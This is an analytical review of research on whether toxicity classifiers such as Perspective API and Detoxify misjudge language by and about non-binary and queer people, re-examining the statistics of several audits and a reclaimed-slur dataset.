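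The comparison is also relative to the other terms on the list, several of which had high scores. A value of 19 per cent does not mean that a sentence scored lower with "nonbinary" than with no identity term. It is also unclear why the value fell between the two versions. The added training text may have lowered scores for "nonbinary", or scores for other terms may have risen above them. The value for "male" fell in a similar way.

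Word counts in the training data explain only part of the pattern. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments (0.01 per cent) than in comments overall (0.03 per cent), so a model that relied only on the word's frequency should have treated it as harmless. Yet harmless sentences with "bisexual" scored high in both versions of Perspective. One possible reason is that Perspective's training data differed from the Wikipedia comments. Another is that language models treat words from similar contexts alike, so the model may have extended to "bisexual" some of the toxicity it associated with "gay". "Nonbinary" may have been too rare for the model to learn such an association, but this is a guess, as the word is not among the 13 whose frequencies Dixon and colleagues list.

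Jigsaw has since replaced both models that produced these results, and the byte-based model it introduced in 2022 processes rare words differently. The percentages in the table can help readers judge studies that used Perspective in its first years, but they are not suitable for correcting scores from later versions.

### Comments that mention transgender people

Template sentences are short and artificial, so Borkan and colleagues also examined the real comments in their dataset. For several groups, the table gives the share of comments mentioning the group that human raters found toxic.

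| Comments that mention | Toxic share | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian people | 28.38% | 10,997 |
| Heterosexual people | 22.77% | 1,291 |
| Transgender people | 21.29% | 2,499 |
| Men | 15.03% | 44,484 |
| Women | 13.68% | 53,429 |
| Anything (the whole dataset) | 8.00% | 1,804,875 |

Comments that mention transgender people were 2.7 times as likely to be toxic as comments overall, many of which mention no group at all. They were 1.6 times as likely to be toxic as comments that mention women, and 1.4 times as likely as comments that mention men. Some of the difference from comments overall is therefore associated with any discussion of gender.

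A toxic comment can mention a group without attacking it. The share for heterosexual people is slightly higher than for transgender people, probably because commenters tend to use the word "heterosexual" in arguments about gay people. Some of the roughly 530 toxic comments that mention transgender people will be insults aimed at their opponents, and the table doesn't separate these from attacks on transgender people.

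If the labels are right, even a scorer with equal error rates would give these comments higher scores. A scorer that flags 70 per cent of toxic comments and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, as for group A in the invented example above, would flag 15 per cent of the comments that mention transgender people and 6 per cent of all comments. The template sentences are better evidence of error because the toxic share was the same for every term.

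The raters' form had no non-binary option, so researchers cannot pick out the comments about non-binary people in these data. One rater might have filed a comment about a non-binary person under "Transgender", another under "Other gender", and a third under both. The 2,499 comments mix remarks about trans women, trans men and possibly non-binary people with general arguments about transgender rights. Borkan and colleagues give no toxic share for "Other gender", and that category would not isolate non-binary people either. Results for the mixed category cannot substitute for results about non-binary people, because the words "transgender" and "nonbinary" had very different effects in the template sentences.

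The real comments also showed that the remedy helped mainly with short texts. Dixon and colleagues had added most of their examples at short lengths, where the imbalance was greatest. Between the two versions of Perspective, scores for comments under 100 characters improved for most identity groups, but results for all comments together changed much less. In both versions, harmless comments that discussed an identity still tended to score too high. A model can therefore do well on a test made of one-line sentences and still misjudge the longer comments that people write.

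### Later tests with broader categories

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers, many of them made from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, including "trans people". They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its identity attack score instead of its toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective correctly classified 80.8 per cent of the 421 cases about trans people, which was no worse than its accuracy for the other six groups, which ranged from 79.6 to 80.8 per cent.

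Perspective treated the seven groups equally overall, but it wrongly flagged 16 per cent of neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]", 46 per cent of positive ones such as "I love [group]", and 96 per cent of sentences that reject hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Röttger and colleagues report these rates only for all groups together, so the overall accuracy could hide a difference between trans people and other groups on harmless sentences. They did not test any non-binary term, and results for identity attack may not carry over to toxicity scores, because a score meant to detect attacks on groups is more likely to react to a group's name.

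Audits of moderation services use even broader groups. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five services, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, on seven datasets. They divided each group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset. A value above 1 means the service wrongly flags texts related to the group more often than usual. Seven of the nine groups had values above 1, all except straight people and Christians. The services tended to mistake LGBT content for sexual content. Both this audit and *Lost in Moderation*, which found that moderation services rely heavily on identity terms, treat LGBT people as a single group. Either result could come entirely from words like "gay", even if "nonbinary" had no effect or made a flag less likely.

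*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset, separates non-binary language, although it covers slang more than identity terms. It contains 3,405 sentences with queer slang from Reddit, film and television subtitles, and podcasts. The authors judged every sentence harmless, with 33 volunteers checking part of the collection, so any sentence a classifier flags is a false positive. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data flagged 7.8 per cent of the sentences. HateBERT, a hate speech model trained to detect veiled hostility, flagged 31.2 per cent. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Without a comparable set of harmless sentences in ordinary English, these results do not establish whether classifiers make more errors on queer slang.

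Veloso and colleagues also measured how well a set of small language models could predict the sentences. The models did worst on non-binary slang and drag slang, but one classifier gave its highest toxicity scores to gay men's slang and the other to bisexual women's slang. Language that a model predicts poorly does not automatically get a high toxicity score, which fits the low scores for "nonbinary" in early Perspective. However, the language models and the classifiers are different systems trained on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

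### Pronouns

Non-binary people may use "they" or neopronouns, newer forms such as "xe" and "fae". Researchers have tested how language models handle pronouns more than how toxicity scorers do, and mostly to check for misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender).

Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, gave language models 2,880 prompts about people who use "she", "he", "they", "xe", "ey" or "fae", and checked which pronouns the models used in their continuations. The models misgendered people most often after prompts with neopronouns, followed by "they". Two studies from 2025, Tang and colleagues' *Do They Understand Them?* and the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, also assess how language models handle binary pronouns, "they" and neopronouns. Using the wrong pronoun for someone is an error, but it does not change anyone's toxicity score.

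Ovalle and colleagues used toxicity scores in a second experiment. They combined 52 gender labels, 18 ways of stating a person's gender and 1,520 names into 1.4 million prompts, and had language models continue them. On average, the continuations scored most toxic when the prompt described someone as transgender or non-binary. The continuations themselves differed, so this finding is about the text that models such as GPT-2 wrote. If a model writes hostile things after a prompt that describes someone as genderfluid, a high score is correct. People would have to label the continuations before any of the difference could be attributed to the scorer.

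None of these studies compares the toxicity score of "She is late for work" with that of "They are late for work" or "Xe is late for work". Prabhakaran and colleagues' swap test, described above, replaced pronouns with the names of controversial people, not with other pronouns. It therefore remains unknown whether "they" or "xe" raises a toxicity score. A swap test could measure this without new human labels if the sentences were plainly harmless.

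## Texts written by people with non-binary pronouns

Toxicity scorers take only the text as input, so if people with non-binary pronouns get higher scores, the difference must come from the wording of their texts. The main evidence that their scores are higher comes from Dorn and colleagues, who compared eight pronoun groups on Twitter. Nobody read the tweets to judge whether they were toxic, so the study can't show whether the scorers made more errors on some groups' tweets than on others'.

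### Eight pronoun groups on Twitter

Dorn and colleagues sampled up to 600 users from each pronoun group in their collection of Covid-19 tweets, for a total of 4,051 people. They then downloaded up to 1,000 of each person's latest tweets before 30 September 2022, on any subject, and collected 3,868,757 in all. They scored these with Detoxify, not Perspective API, and called a tweet highly toxic if it scored above 0.9.

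The study has three versions. Dorn and colleagues posted the first in March 2023, with 14 groups and only 1,383 users. A revised preprint introduced the larger sample, and the 2024 conference paper kept it. The table below draws on the revised preprint, the only version with a full table of high-scoring tweets and swearing. The last two columns are calculated from the preprint's counts.

| Pronoun group | Users | Tweets above 0.9 | Tweets with a swear word | Swearing tweets above 0.9 | Other tweets above 0.9 |
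|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 508 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 7% | 1.3% |
| he | 559 | 2.8% | 17.1% | 9% | 1.6% |
| she/they | 508 | 3.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 1.8% |
| they | 560 | 4.1% | 15.4% | 16% | 1.9% |
| he/they | 514 | 4.2% | 15.4% | 17% | 1.9% |
| she/he/they | 557 | 4.7% | 14.6% | 20% | 2.1% |
| they/xe | 468 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 22% | 2.4% |
| he/they/xe | 377 | 5.9% | 14.2% | 25% | 2.8% |

The table lists the groups from largest to smallest in the Covid-19 collection, and the share of highly toxic tweets rises with each row. The group with the highest share, "he/they/xe", has only 1,015 users in the whole collection, about one in 390 of those with non-binary pronouns. Weighted by group size in the collection, the share is 4.1 per cent for non-binary pronouns and 2.5 per cent for "she" and "he" together.

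Most tweets in every group score close to zero. The median score is 0.0009 for "he", 0.0010 for "she", 0.0028 for "they/xe" and 0.0032 for "he/they/xe". No reader would notice a difference of 0.002, so the practical difference between groups lies in the few per cent of tweets with the highest scores.

Dorn and colleagues also compared how much attention the groups received. A typical "he" user averaged 2.5 likes per tweet, compared with 1.1 for a typical "he/they/xe" user. According to the published version, the "she" and "he" groups made up about a quarter of the sample but more than three quarters of its verified users. The researchers recorded verification status before Twitter began selling it, so the verified accounts were mostly ones that the platform considered notable.

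### Problems with the figures

In both the revised preprint and the published version, Dorn and colleagues write that less than 1 per cent of each group's tweets are highly toxic. The preprint's table contradicts this for all eight groups. The conflict remains if the counts of high-scoring tweets are divided by all the tweets sampled from each group, which gives 1.9 per cent for "she" and 4.5 per cent for "he/they/xe". The published version omits the table and gives only the lower figure.

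Other numbers are also inconsistent. The counts and percentages in the table imply a total of about 3.0 million tweets, not the reported 3.87 million. Dorn and colleagues may have left some tweets out, but they don't say so. The "she/he/they" group averages 1,097 tweets per user, although the limit was 1,000.

The published version calls the dataset NB-TwitCorpus3M and describes it as about 3 million tweets, mostly by users with non-binary pronouns. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on slurs, uses the same name for 3 million tweets by about 3,000 users, all with non-binary pronouns. That second description fits the six non-binary groups alone, which have 2,984 users and 2.9 million tweets.

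It is not certain which Detoxify model produced the results. The revised preprint names the *unbiased* model and reports an AUC of 92.11 (out of 100) for it. But Hanu and Thewlis's documentation for Detoxify lists 92.11 as the score of the *multilingual* model and 93.74 as that of the *unbiased* one. Dorn and colleagues may have used the *unbiased* model and copied the wrong number. Anyone reproducing the study should run both models.

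The score gap has the same direction in the text and the table, but a figure such as 5.9 per cent is too uncertain to treat as exact in another calculation.

### Is the difference due to chance?

Dorn and colleagues compared the scores of binary and non-binary users and obtained a *t*-statistic of −125.72. A *t*-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant if the statistic lies beyond about ±2. The value of −125.72 overstates the strength of the evidence because the calculation treats every tweet as an independent observation. The sample contains about 955 tweets per person, and someone who swears or argues in one tweet is more likely to do so in the next.

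The usual correction multiplies the variance by a design effect,

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*,

where *n* is the number of tweets per user and *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of two tweets by the same user. Dorn and colleagues don't report *ρ*. If it were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 954 × 0.05 = 48.7. The standard error would grow by the square root of that, about 7, and the *t*-statistic would shrink to about −18. Even in the most extreme case, where all of a person's tweets have the same score (*ρ* = 1), it would be about −4. Chance in the selection of users is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overall difference.

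A *t*-statistic grows with the sample size as well as the difference between groups, so a large one can come from a small difference. Calculated from the *t*-statistic of −125.72 and the numbers of tweets, the difference in average score between the two sets of users is about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small.

The rank correlation between a tweet's toxicity score and how small its author's pronoun group is was 0.16. The revised preprint calls this correlation "significant", while the published version calls it "strong". It is weak by any common standard. Its square is less than 0.03, so group size accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the ranks. In the table, smaller pronoun groups have higher overall scores without exception, but an author's pronoun group is a poor predictor of how a particular tweet will score.

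Results for single groups are less stable than the overall difference. In the first version, which had about 100 users per group, "he/they/xe" was among the groups with the lowest mean and median scores. Dorn and colleagues wrote there that they wanted to see what would happen if they sampled the users again. In the revised preprint, the same group had the highest median and the highest share of scores above 0.9. Overall, non-binary groups posted more high-scoring tweets than binary ones in both samples.

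### The part that swearing plays

Users with non-binary pronouns swear less than those in the "she" and "he" groups. In the revised preprint, 17.1 per cent of tweets in those two groups contain a profanity, compared with 13.9 to 15.4 per cent in the other six. Since the groups that swear most have the fewest tweets with high toxicity scores, Dorn and colleagues conclude that profanity is not linked to the score.

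That conclusion doesn't follow, because it rests on a comparison between groups, and the question is about individual tweets. Within each group, a tweet with a swear word is 5.6 to 9.2 times as likely to score above 0.9 as a tweet without one. In every group, more than half of the tweets rated highly toxic contain profanity. Hanu and Thewlis themselves warn that Detoxify is likely to rate a comment with swear words as toxic whatever its tone or intent, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating.

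According to the table, more frequent swearing does not explain why people with non-binary pronouns score higher. If "he/they/xe" users swore as often as they do now, but their tweets scored above 0.9 at the rates of the "she" group (7 per cent with swearing and 1.3 per cent without), 2.2 per cent of their tweets would score above 0.9, slightly below the "she" group's 2.4 per cent. The actual share is 5.9 per cent because their tweets score above 0.9 more often both with and without swear words. Tweets with swear words account for 2.2 of the 3.5 percentage points between the two groups.

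A swearing tweet from a "he/they/xe" user is more than three times as likely to score above 0.9 as one from a "she" user, and word choice may partly explain why. Dorn and colleagues identified swearing with a list of more than 1,600 English profanities and variants from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The list ranges from bodily fluids to racial insults and includes a category for sexual orientation and gender, so a tweet with a slur counts the same as one with a mild oath. If non-binary users swear less but use more words from that category, whether as insults or as reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use without contempt), their swearing tweets could well score higher. The list also rates each word's severity, so researchers could check this without new human labels.

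### Rival explanations

The measured shares of toxic tweets in the "she" and "he/they/xe" groups differ by 3.5 percentage points, and the formulas for measured shares give the minimum difference that each explanation requires. If Detoxify had the same error rates for both groups, the true shares would have to differ by at least 3.5 points. If the true shares were equal and Detoxify caught toxic tweets equally well in both groups, it would have to wrongly mark as toxic at least 3.5 more of every 100 harmless tweets by "he/they/xe" users than by "she" users. Either explanation is possible, and so is a mixture of the two.

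Dorn and colleagues favour the explanation that Detoxify misclassifies language used in queer communities. Their follow-up cites research on mock rudeness, which many trans and non-binary people use to build solidarity. It also starts from tweets in the same dataset that were scored as highly toxic although their slurs were potentially harmless. Such errors evidently occur, but their frequency is unknown because the researchers selected those tweets deliberately. Measuring it would require a random sample with human labels.

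People who report abuse may quote it, which can raise the toxicity scores of their own tweets. One of the four high-scoring tweets printed as examples in the revised preprint is by a user who had just received a death threat, and it scored 0.998 while quoting the slurs in that threat. The user had binary pronouns, so the example supports the idea that quoting abuse can raise scores, but not that this affects non-binary users more. Coders could mark which high-scoring tweets quote or report someone else's words and compare the groups.

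Retweets raise a similar problem. Another of the four examples begins with "RT", so at least some of the scored tweets contain words that the user shared but did not write. Dropping retweets would be an easy first check on whether the gap appears in these users' own writing.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What are Your Pronouns?*, studied the same Covid-19 collection and found that words such as "queer", "trans", "lesbian", "disabled" and "autistic" are typical of profiles with non-binary pronouns. These users probably tweet about these subjects more than others do. If Detoxify reacts to identity terms as early Perspective did, such tweets would score higher even without a distinctive style. Dorn and colleagues did not separate tweets by topic. Comparing the groups only on tweets without identity terms would partly test this explanation, and comparing them on tweets about the same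 subject would test it more fully.

Another result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that the differences in wording are modest. They trained a neural network to predict from a user's latest 20 tweets whether the profile listed "he", "she" or non-binary pronouns. It reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 46 per cent, compared with about 33 for guessing. But all the tweets were about Covid-19, which may hide differences that appear when people write about their own lives.

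Users with non-binary pronouns are probably younger on average, and younger people write differently, but Dorn and colleagues had no data on age. Swearing, the most obvious difference between generations, can't fully explain the disparity, since the non-binary groups swear less. Slang and irony could still contribute. A study that asked users for their age could compare people of the same age across pronoun groups.

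Everyone in the sample had tweeted about Covid-19 in 2020 or 2021, which may select for people who like to argue about politics. This would distort the comparison only if it affected some groups more than others. Restricting the sample to users who list pronouns may well have affected the groups differently. Jiang and colleagues counted twice as many tweets by "she" users as by "he" users, although surveys found equal numbers of women and men on Twitter, and words such as "feminist" and "blacklivesmatter" were typical of both groups' profiles. Men who list "he/him" are therefore unusual among men. Some of them may list pronouns on accounts they use for work, where people tend to be polite, and the many verified users in the two binary groups support this explanation. The published version suggests adding users who list no pronouns, which would show whether the non-binary groups score unusually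 high or the binary groups unusually low.

Dorn and colleagues recorded each user's pronouns as of their first tweet in the collection, as early as January 2020, but they scored tweets from as late as September 2022. Some users will have changed their pronouns in between, which would usually make the differences between groups look smaller.

Users with non-binary pronouns may in fact post more insults and threats, for instance in reply to people who attack them. In the first version of the study, a program that detects emotions found more negative and fewer positive emotions in tweets from the smaller pronoun groups, especially in replies. This is some evidence that their tone differs, but anger is not the same as toxicity, and the program may misread the same tweets that Detoxify misreads. Only people who read the tweets in context can settle the question.

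Researchers would not have to read many tweets to separate error from real hostility. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the "she" group's tweets scored as highly toxic deserve the label. Among "he/they/xe" users, the share would be about 20 per cent if false positives caused the whole gap between the groups, and about 80 per cent if real toxicity caused it and error rates were equal. Labelling a few hundred tweets per group, from as many different users as possible, could distinguish these cases. To find the cause of any errors, readers would also have to note what the user was doing in each tweet, such as joking with a friend or quoting an insult, which would take more work.

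### Replies to the same users

Dorn and colleagues collected up to ten replies to each original tweet by a smaller sample of these users, 95,381 replies in all. Replies to the non-binary groups at the bottom of the table typically had higher toxicity scores. The median was 0.0016 for replies to "he" users and 0.0023 for replies to "she" users, compared with 0.0047 for "they/xe" and 0.0048 for "he/they/xe". In every group, the median reply scored higher than the median tweet by the users themselves.

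The pattern is less clear for highly toxic replies. Dorn and colleagues write in the revised preprint that non-binary groups appear to receive more of them, but they report only the difference between each group's share of highly toxic replies received and its share of highly toxic tweets sent. The share received is 1.6 percentage points higher than the share sent for "he" users, 0.1 points lower for "they" users and 0.3 points lower for "he/they/xe" users. The preprint gives conflicting figures for the shares sent. If its table is right, about 4.4 per cent of the replies "he" users receive are highly toxic, compared with 4.0 per cent for "they" users and 5.6 per cent for "he/they/xe" users. If its statement that all groups send less than 1 per cent is right, "he" users receive a larger share of highly toxic replies than either of the other two groups.

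A higher score for replies could reflect more abuse from strangers, or it could come from friends who write in the same style as the recipient. Jiang and colleagues found that, among the 1,000 most-mentioned accounts in the collection, those with non-binary pronouns were ten times as likely to be mentioned by people who list pronouns as by people who don't. If many replies come from within the community, an error in scoring its language would raise the scores of both sent and received tweets. Dorn and colleagues found that groups that send more highly toxic tweets also tend to receive more, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with real quarrels in which both sides are rude.

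The researchers identified replies by Twitter's conversation number, which every tweet in a thread shares. The replies "received" therefore include the users' own follow-up tweets and exchanges between other people, unless the researchers removed these. The published version lists the senders of replies as a subject for further research, and data on who they were and whether they followed the recipient would help most.

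### From "may" to "misclassified"

As they revised their paper, Dorn and colleagues became more willing to attribute the score gap to bias in the scorer, although nobody had labelled the tweets. In the first version, they wrote that they could not rule out such bias and planned to check the scores against human labels, some from crowd workers and some of their own. In the revised preprint, they hypothesised that Detoxify "may contain" a bias against queer dialect. They were about as careful in the published version, writing that the gap "may stem from dialect bias". But in its introduction they also stated as a finding that non-binary groups "post more toxic messages", which assumes that the scores are accurate rather than biased.

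The follow-up cites the earlier study as showing that users with non-binary pronouns "are flagged for toxicity at alarmingly high rates". The wording is dramatic, but it still describes scores. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024), a news article from the researchers' university, goes further and says the tweets are "more likely to be misclassified as toxic", even when they contain nothing harmful. The earlier study can't support that claim. In the same article, Kristina Lerman, a co-author of both studies, is more careful and warns that what researchers observe through AI models "may not accurately reflect reality".

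Someone who reads only the news article would think the error gap is established. A social scientist might then lower non-binary users' scores to correct for it, which would hide any real difference.

### Other audits that group texts by author

Jiang and Vosoughi had compared Perspective scores between groups of authors three years before. They asked three crowd workers to guess the age, race and gender of each of 3,000 active Twitter users from the user's profile, and accepted a guess if two of the three agreed. They then scored up to 3,200 tweets per user, leaving out retweets, quote tweets and tweets in other languages. They report significant differences between age groups and between racial groups, but not between genders.

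This doesn't contradict Dorn and colleagues, because the scorer was different and crowd workers can hardly tell from a photo and a short description that someone is non-binary. In a separate test with 100 profiles, Jiang and Vosoughi found that the workers' agreement about gender changed significantly depending on whether they saw a profile's text or its pictures. Their audit has no group that corresponds to non-binary users.

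Jiang and Vosoughi's study does support the point about swearing. Profanity was the strongest indicator of a high score. An exclamation about a spider web with one swear word scored 0.91, while a tweet that called immigrants "invaders" scored 0.47. Jiang and Vosoughi looked through the highest-scoring tweets and judged the vast majority to be false positives. They did not label a random sample, so the study gives no error rate for any group.

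Dorn and colleagues also cite an audit in which tweets by drag queens from the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* scored as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Many drag queens are men who use "he" outside their act, so the result concerns a style of speech that some non-binary people share and can't replace a measurement of non-binary authors.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of pronoun groups on new data in 2025 or 2026, but suitable data now exist outside Twitter. Carlos Hartmann's *Reddit FlairShare* (2025) collects all the comments of Reddit users who state their pronouns in the label next to their username, 72 million words and punctuation marks in total. Reddit sorts comments into forums by subject, so researchers could hold the topic roughly constant by comparing pronoun groups within the same forum, which Dorn and colleagues could not do. Researchers would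 still need people to label a sample of the comments.

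## Reclaimed slurs, mock insults and who decides what is harmful

Slurs make it hard to separate a scorer's errors from real hostility. The same word can be an attack from a stranger or a greeting from a friend, and a rater who sees only a single tweet often can't tell which it is. Dorn and colleagues suspect that friendly uses of hostile words help explain the higher toxicity scores of people with non-binary pronouns. To test this, researchers have to decide whose judgement counts as correct.

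### Friendly uses of hostile words

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two ways members of a targeted group can reclaim a slur. In pride reclamation, people present the word as an acceptable name for the group, as many now do with "queer". In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie within the group but remains unacceptable elsewhere. Insular uses are harder to score because whether the sentence is acceptable depends on who wrote it.

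Mock impoliteness is an insult that both sides understand as play. It may contain no slur, and people also use reclaimed slurs for themselves without meaning an insult. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) mentions a tweet in which the drag queen Darienne Lake writes "So proud of this bitch" about someone who had appeared on *American Idol*. Friends often trade insults, but among drag queens the habit also prepares people for hostility from outsiders, which the linguist Sean McKinnon calls "building a thick skin".

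Díaz and colleagues regard reclaimed slurs and mock insults as a form of resistance. They compare them with the insults of the Cynics of ancient Greece, who used them to attack unthinking conventions and trained themselves for hardship. On this view, no word is offensive in itself. Whether a remark offends depends on the relations between the speaker, the recipient, the people it names and anyone else who sees it. A drag queen's joke works because the recipient recognises it as a joke and consents to it.

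Díaz and colleagues acknowledge, however, that recognition and consent are not enough. Two homophobes who bond over anti-gay slurs also understand each other, but their speech harms other people. The test should therefore be how the speech affects everyone, and Díaz and colleagues would allow offensive language where someone can verify that it does no harm. A moderator who knows the people involved might be able to verify this, but a researcher with a million tweets can't. Public posts also reach strangers who lack the context, and even newcomers to drag may mistake the jokes for malice.

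Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, a comment likely to make someone leave the discussion, doesn't settle the matter either, because readers may react differently. Lake's friends would be unlikely to leave over a rude compliment, so a high score for the tweet would be an error if toxicity is judged by their reactions, but it could be correct if the tweet drives strangers away.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

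The best-known evidence on mock impoliteness comes from Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* They used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity levels than those of the white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues also read tweets and found cases in which Perspective did not account for the different meaning of a conventionally offensive word in LGBTQ speech.

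The contrast may arise because Perspective scores the drag queens' jokes too high, or because it scores the white nationalists' racism too low. As Díaz and colleagues recount, the study compares playful swearing with racist tweets that received low scores. A low score for a calmly worded racist tweet may not be an error by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which fits polite attacks poorly. In that case, the score shows a limit of toxicity as a measure of racism and is not evidence of how Perspective treats queer speech.

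Reading tweets can show that Perspective makes such errors, but not how often. Later papers have sometimes reported a stronger result than the original study found. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, write that non-toxic tweets by drag queens are more likely to score as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. That claim requires knowing which tweets are non-toxic, whereas the original study compared whole accounts, including their toxic tweets. The original study also predates the model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022, so its scores may not match those in later research.

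### Eight slurs in 109 templates

QueerReclaimLex, the dataset that Dorn and colleagues built for their follow-up on slurs, does have human labels. They started with tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, all by users with non-binary pronouns. They picked the tweets whose slurs were potentially harmless and replaced each slur with a blank, which gave them 109 templates. In one, the writer says that "intergenerational" friendships among the people named by the slur are important. In another, the writer says that "some of us are actually really dumb".

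Dorn and colleagues then filled the blanks with eight words in turn. Five refer to gender, including "sissy" and "femboy". The researchers included the other three, such as "queer", because gender and sexuality overlap in how people identify. They also looked for slurs against non-binary people, but most did not fit the sentences grammatically. QueerReclaimLex therefore combines sentences that non-binary people wrote with slurs that mostly refer to other people.

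Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the network Queer in AI, judged the sentences, with two annotators for each combination of template and slur. Of the four who answered a demographic survey, all were between 25 and 34 and three identified as non-binary. Each annotator judged a sentence twice, once as if its author belonged to the group that the slur refers to (an ingroup author) and once as if the author did not (an outgroup author). By this definition, a non-binary person who uses a slur for gay men may well be an outgroup author.

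The annotators judged 15.5 per cent of the sentences harmful when the author was an ingroup member and 82.4 per cent harmful when the author was an outgroup member. Ingroup authors were most likely to cause harm when they applied the slur to other people. Outgroup authors were less likely to cause harm when they quoted the slur, discussed it, recalled an incident or objected to someone else's use of it.

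Part of the difference between 15.5 and 82.4 per cent comes from the annotators' instructions, so it does not measure only how much authorship matters to gender-diverse readers. Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators a definition of harm with eleven criteria. Nine of them, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, apply only to outgroup authors. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, apply to everyone. An annotator who followed this definition closely could hardly call an ingroup author's insult harmful, however cruel it was.

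Even so, the labels show a limit of any scorer that uses only the text. If the right answer depends on the author for about two thirds of the sentences (82.4 minus 15.5 per cent), such a scorer must be wrong about each of those sentences for one of the two authors. Better training on the same kind of input would not fix this.

Perspective and Detoxify did poorly for both ingroup and outgroup authors. With an outgroup author, 82.4 per cent of all the sentences were harmful, compared with 80 per cent of those that Perspective marked and 78 per cent of those that Detoxify marked. Marking sentences at random would therefore have been about as accurate. Detoxify also missed more than half of the harmful sentences.

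### What a precision of 0.04 means

Dorn and colleagues stress the results for 464 sentences whose wording implies an ingroup author, such as the one containing "some of us". Precision on these sentences was 0.08 for Perspective and 0.04 for Detoxify, so 92 and 96 per cent of their respective flags were wrong.

These figures are low partly because very few of the sentences were harmful. The paper doesn't report the number, but it can be estimated from the recall figures (true positive rates). These are 0.33, 0.40, 0.47, 0.60, 0.73, 0.80, 0.87 and 0.93, all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that about 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful.

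The false positive rate can be calculated from these figures. Perspective's recall of 0.47 means that it marked 7 of the 15 harmful sentences as harmful. With a precision of 0.08, it marked about 7 / 0.08 = 88 sentences in total. The other 81 were harmless, which is 18 per cent of the 449 harmless sentences. The same calculation gives 48 per cent for Detoxify. Because the published figures are rounded, the table gives ranges, narrowed using the published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

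| System | Precision | Harmful sentences marked, of 15 | Harmless sentences wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.08 | 7 | 18–19% |
| Detoxify | 0.04 | 9 | 43–48% |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 0.05 | 14 | 54–59% |
| LLaMA 2, plain prompt | 0.06 | 13 | 44–49% |
| Mistral, plain prompt | 0.08 | 11 | 27–28% |
| GPT-3.5, with author and worked examples | 0.10 | 11 | 15–23% |
| LLaMA 2, with author and worked examples | 0.14 | 11 | 15–16% |
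| Mistral, with author and worked examples | 0.19 | 5 | 5% |

Perspective flagged 18 per cent of the harmless sentences. That is a bad result, but it is a different problem from 92 per cent of its flags being false, a figure that also depends on how few of the sentences were harmful. If half had been harmful, Perspective's precision would have been about 0.7 with the same error rates. Detoxify looks worse by either measure, since it flagged 60 per cent of the harmful sentences and nearly half of the harmless ones. The recall figures are uncertain because only 15 sentences were harmful. For Perspective, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 73 per cent.

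The false positive rates also complicate one of the paper's main conclusions, that language models do worst when the text signals an ingroup author. Precision was lower for those sentences than for all 752 sentences that Dorn and colleagues tested with an ingroup author, but only because a much smaller share of them were harmful. The models wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless ones. If 15.5 per cent of the 752 sentences were harmful, LLaMA 2 with a plain prompt wrongly flagged about 70 per cent of the harmless sentences overall, compared with 44 to 49 per cent of those with an implied ingroup author. GPT-3.5 and Mistral follow the same pattern.

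### How far the result carries

The templates come from tweets with high Detoxify scores, so Detoxify's false positive rate would probably be lower in a random sample of harmless tweets with slurs. Perspective's scores were not used to select the tweets, but it shares training data with Detoxify, so its false positive rate would probably be lower in a random sample too.

The labels also leave out some of the annotators' disagreement. Dorn and colleagues removed 88 sentences that one annotator called harmful and the other harmless, which are the sentences on which a scorer's "error" is a matter of opinion. Other sentences must also have been dropped, because 109 templates and eight slurs make 872 sentences, while the results cover 752 for ingroup authors and 641 for outgroup authors. The annotators may have marked these other sentences as uncertain.

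For ingroup authors, Dorn and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which is also hard to reconcile with the annotators giving the same answer in 83 per cent of cases. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. With three possible answers, two annotators who use them at similar rates agree at least a third of the time by chance, so 83 per cent agreement limits kappa to about 0.75. Dorn and colleagues may have used a weighted version that gives credit for near misses, or calculated kappa after removing the disputed sentences. Either way, the figure overstates the annotators' agreement.

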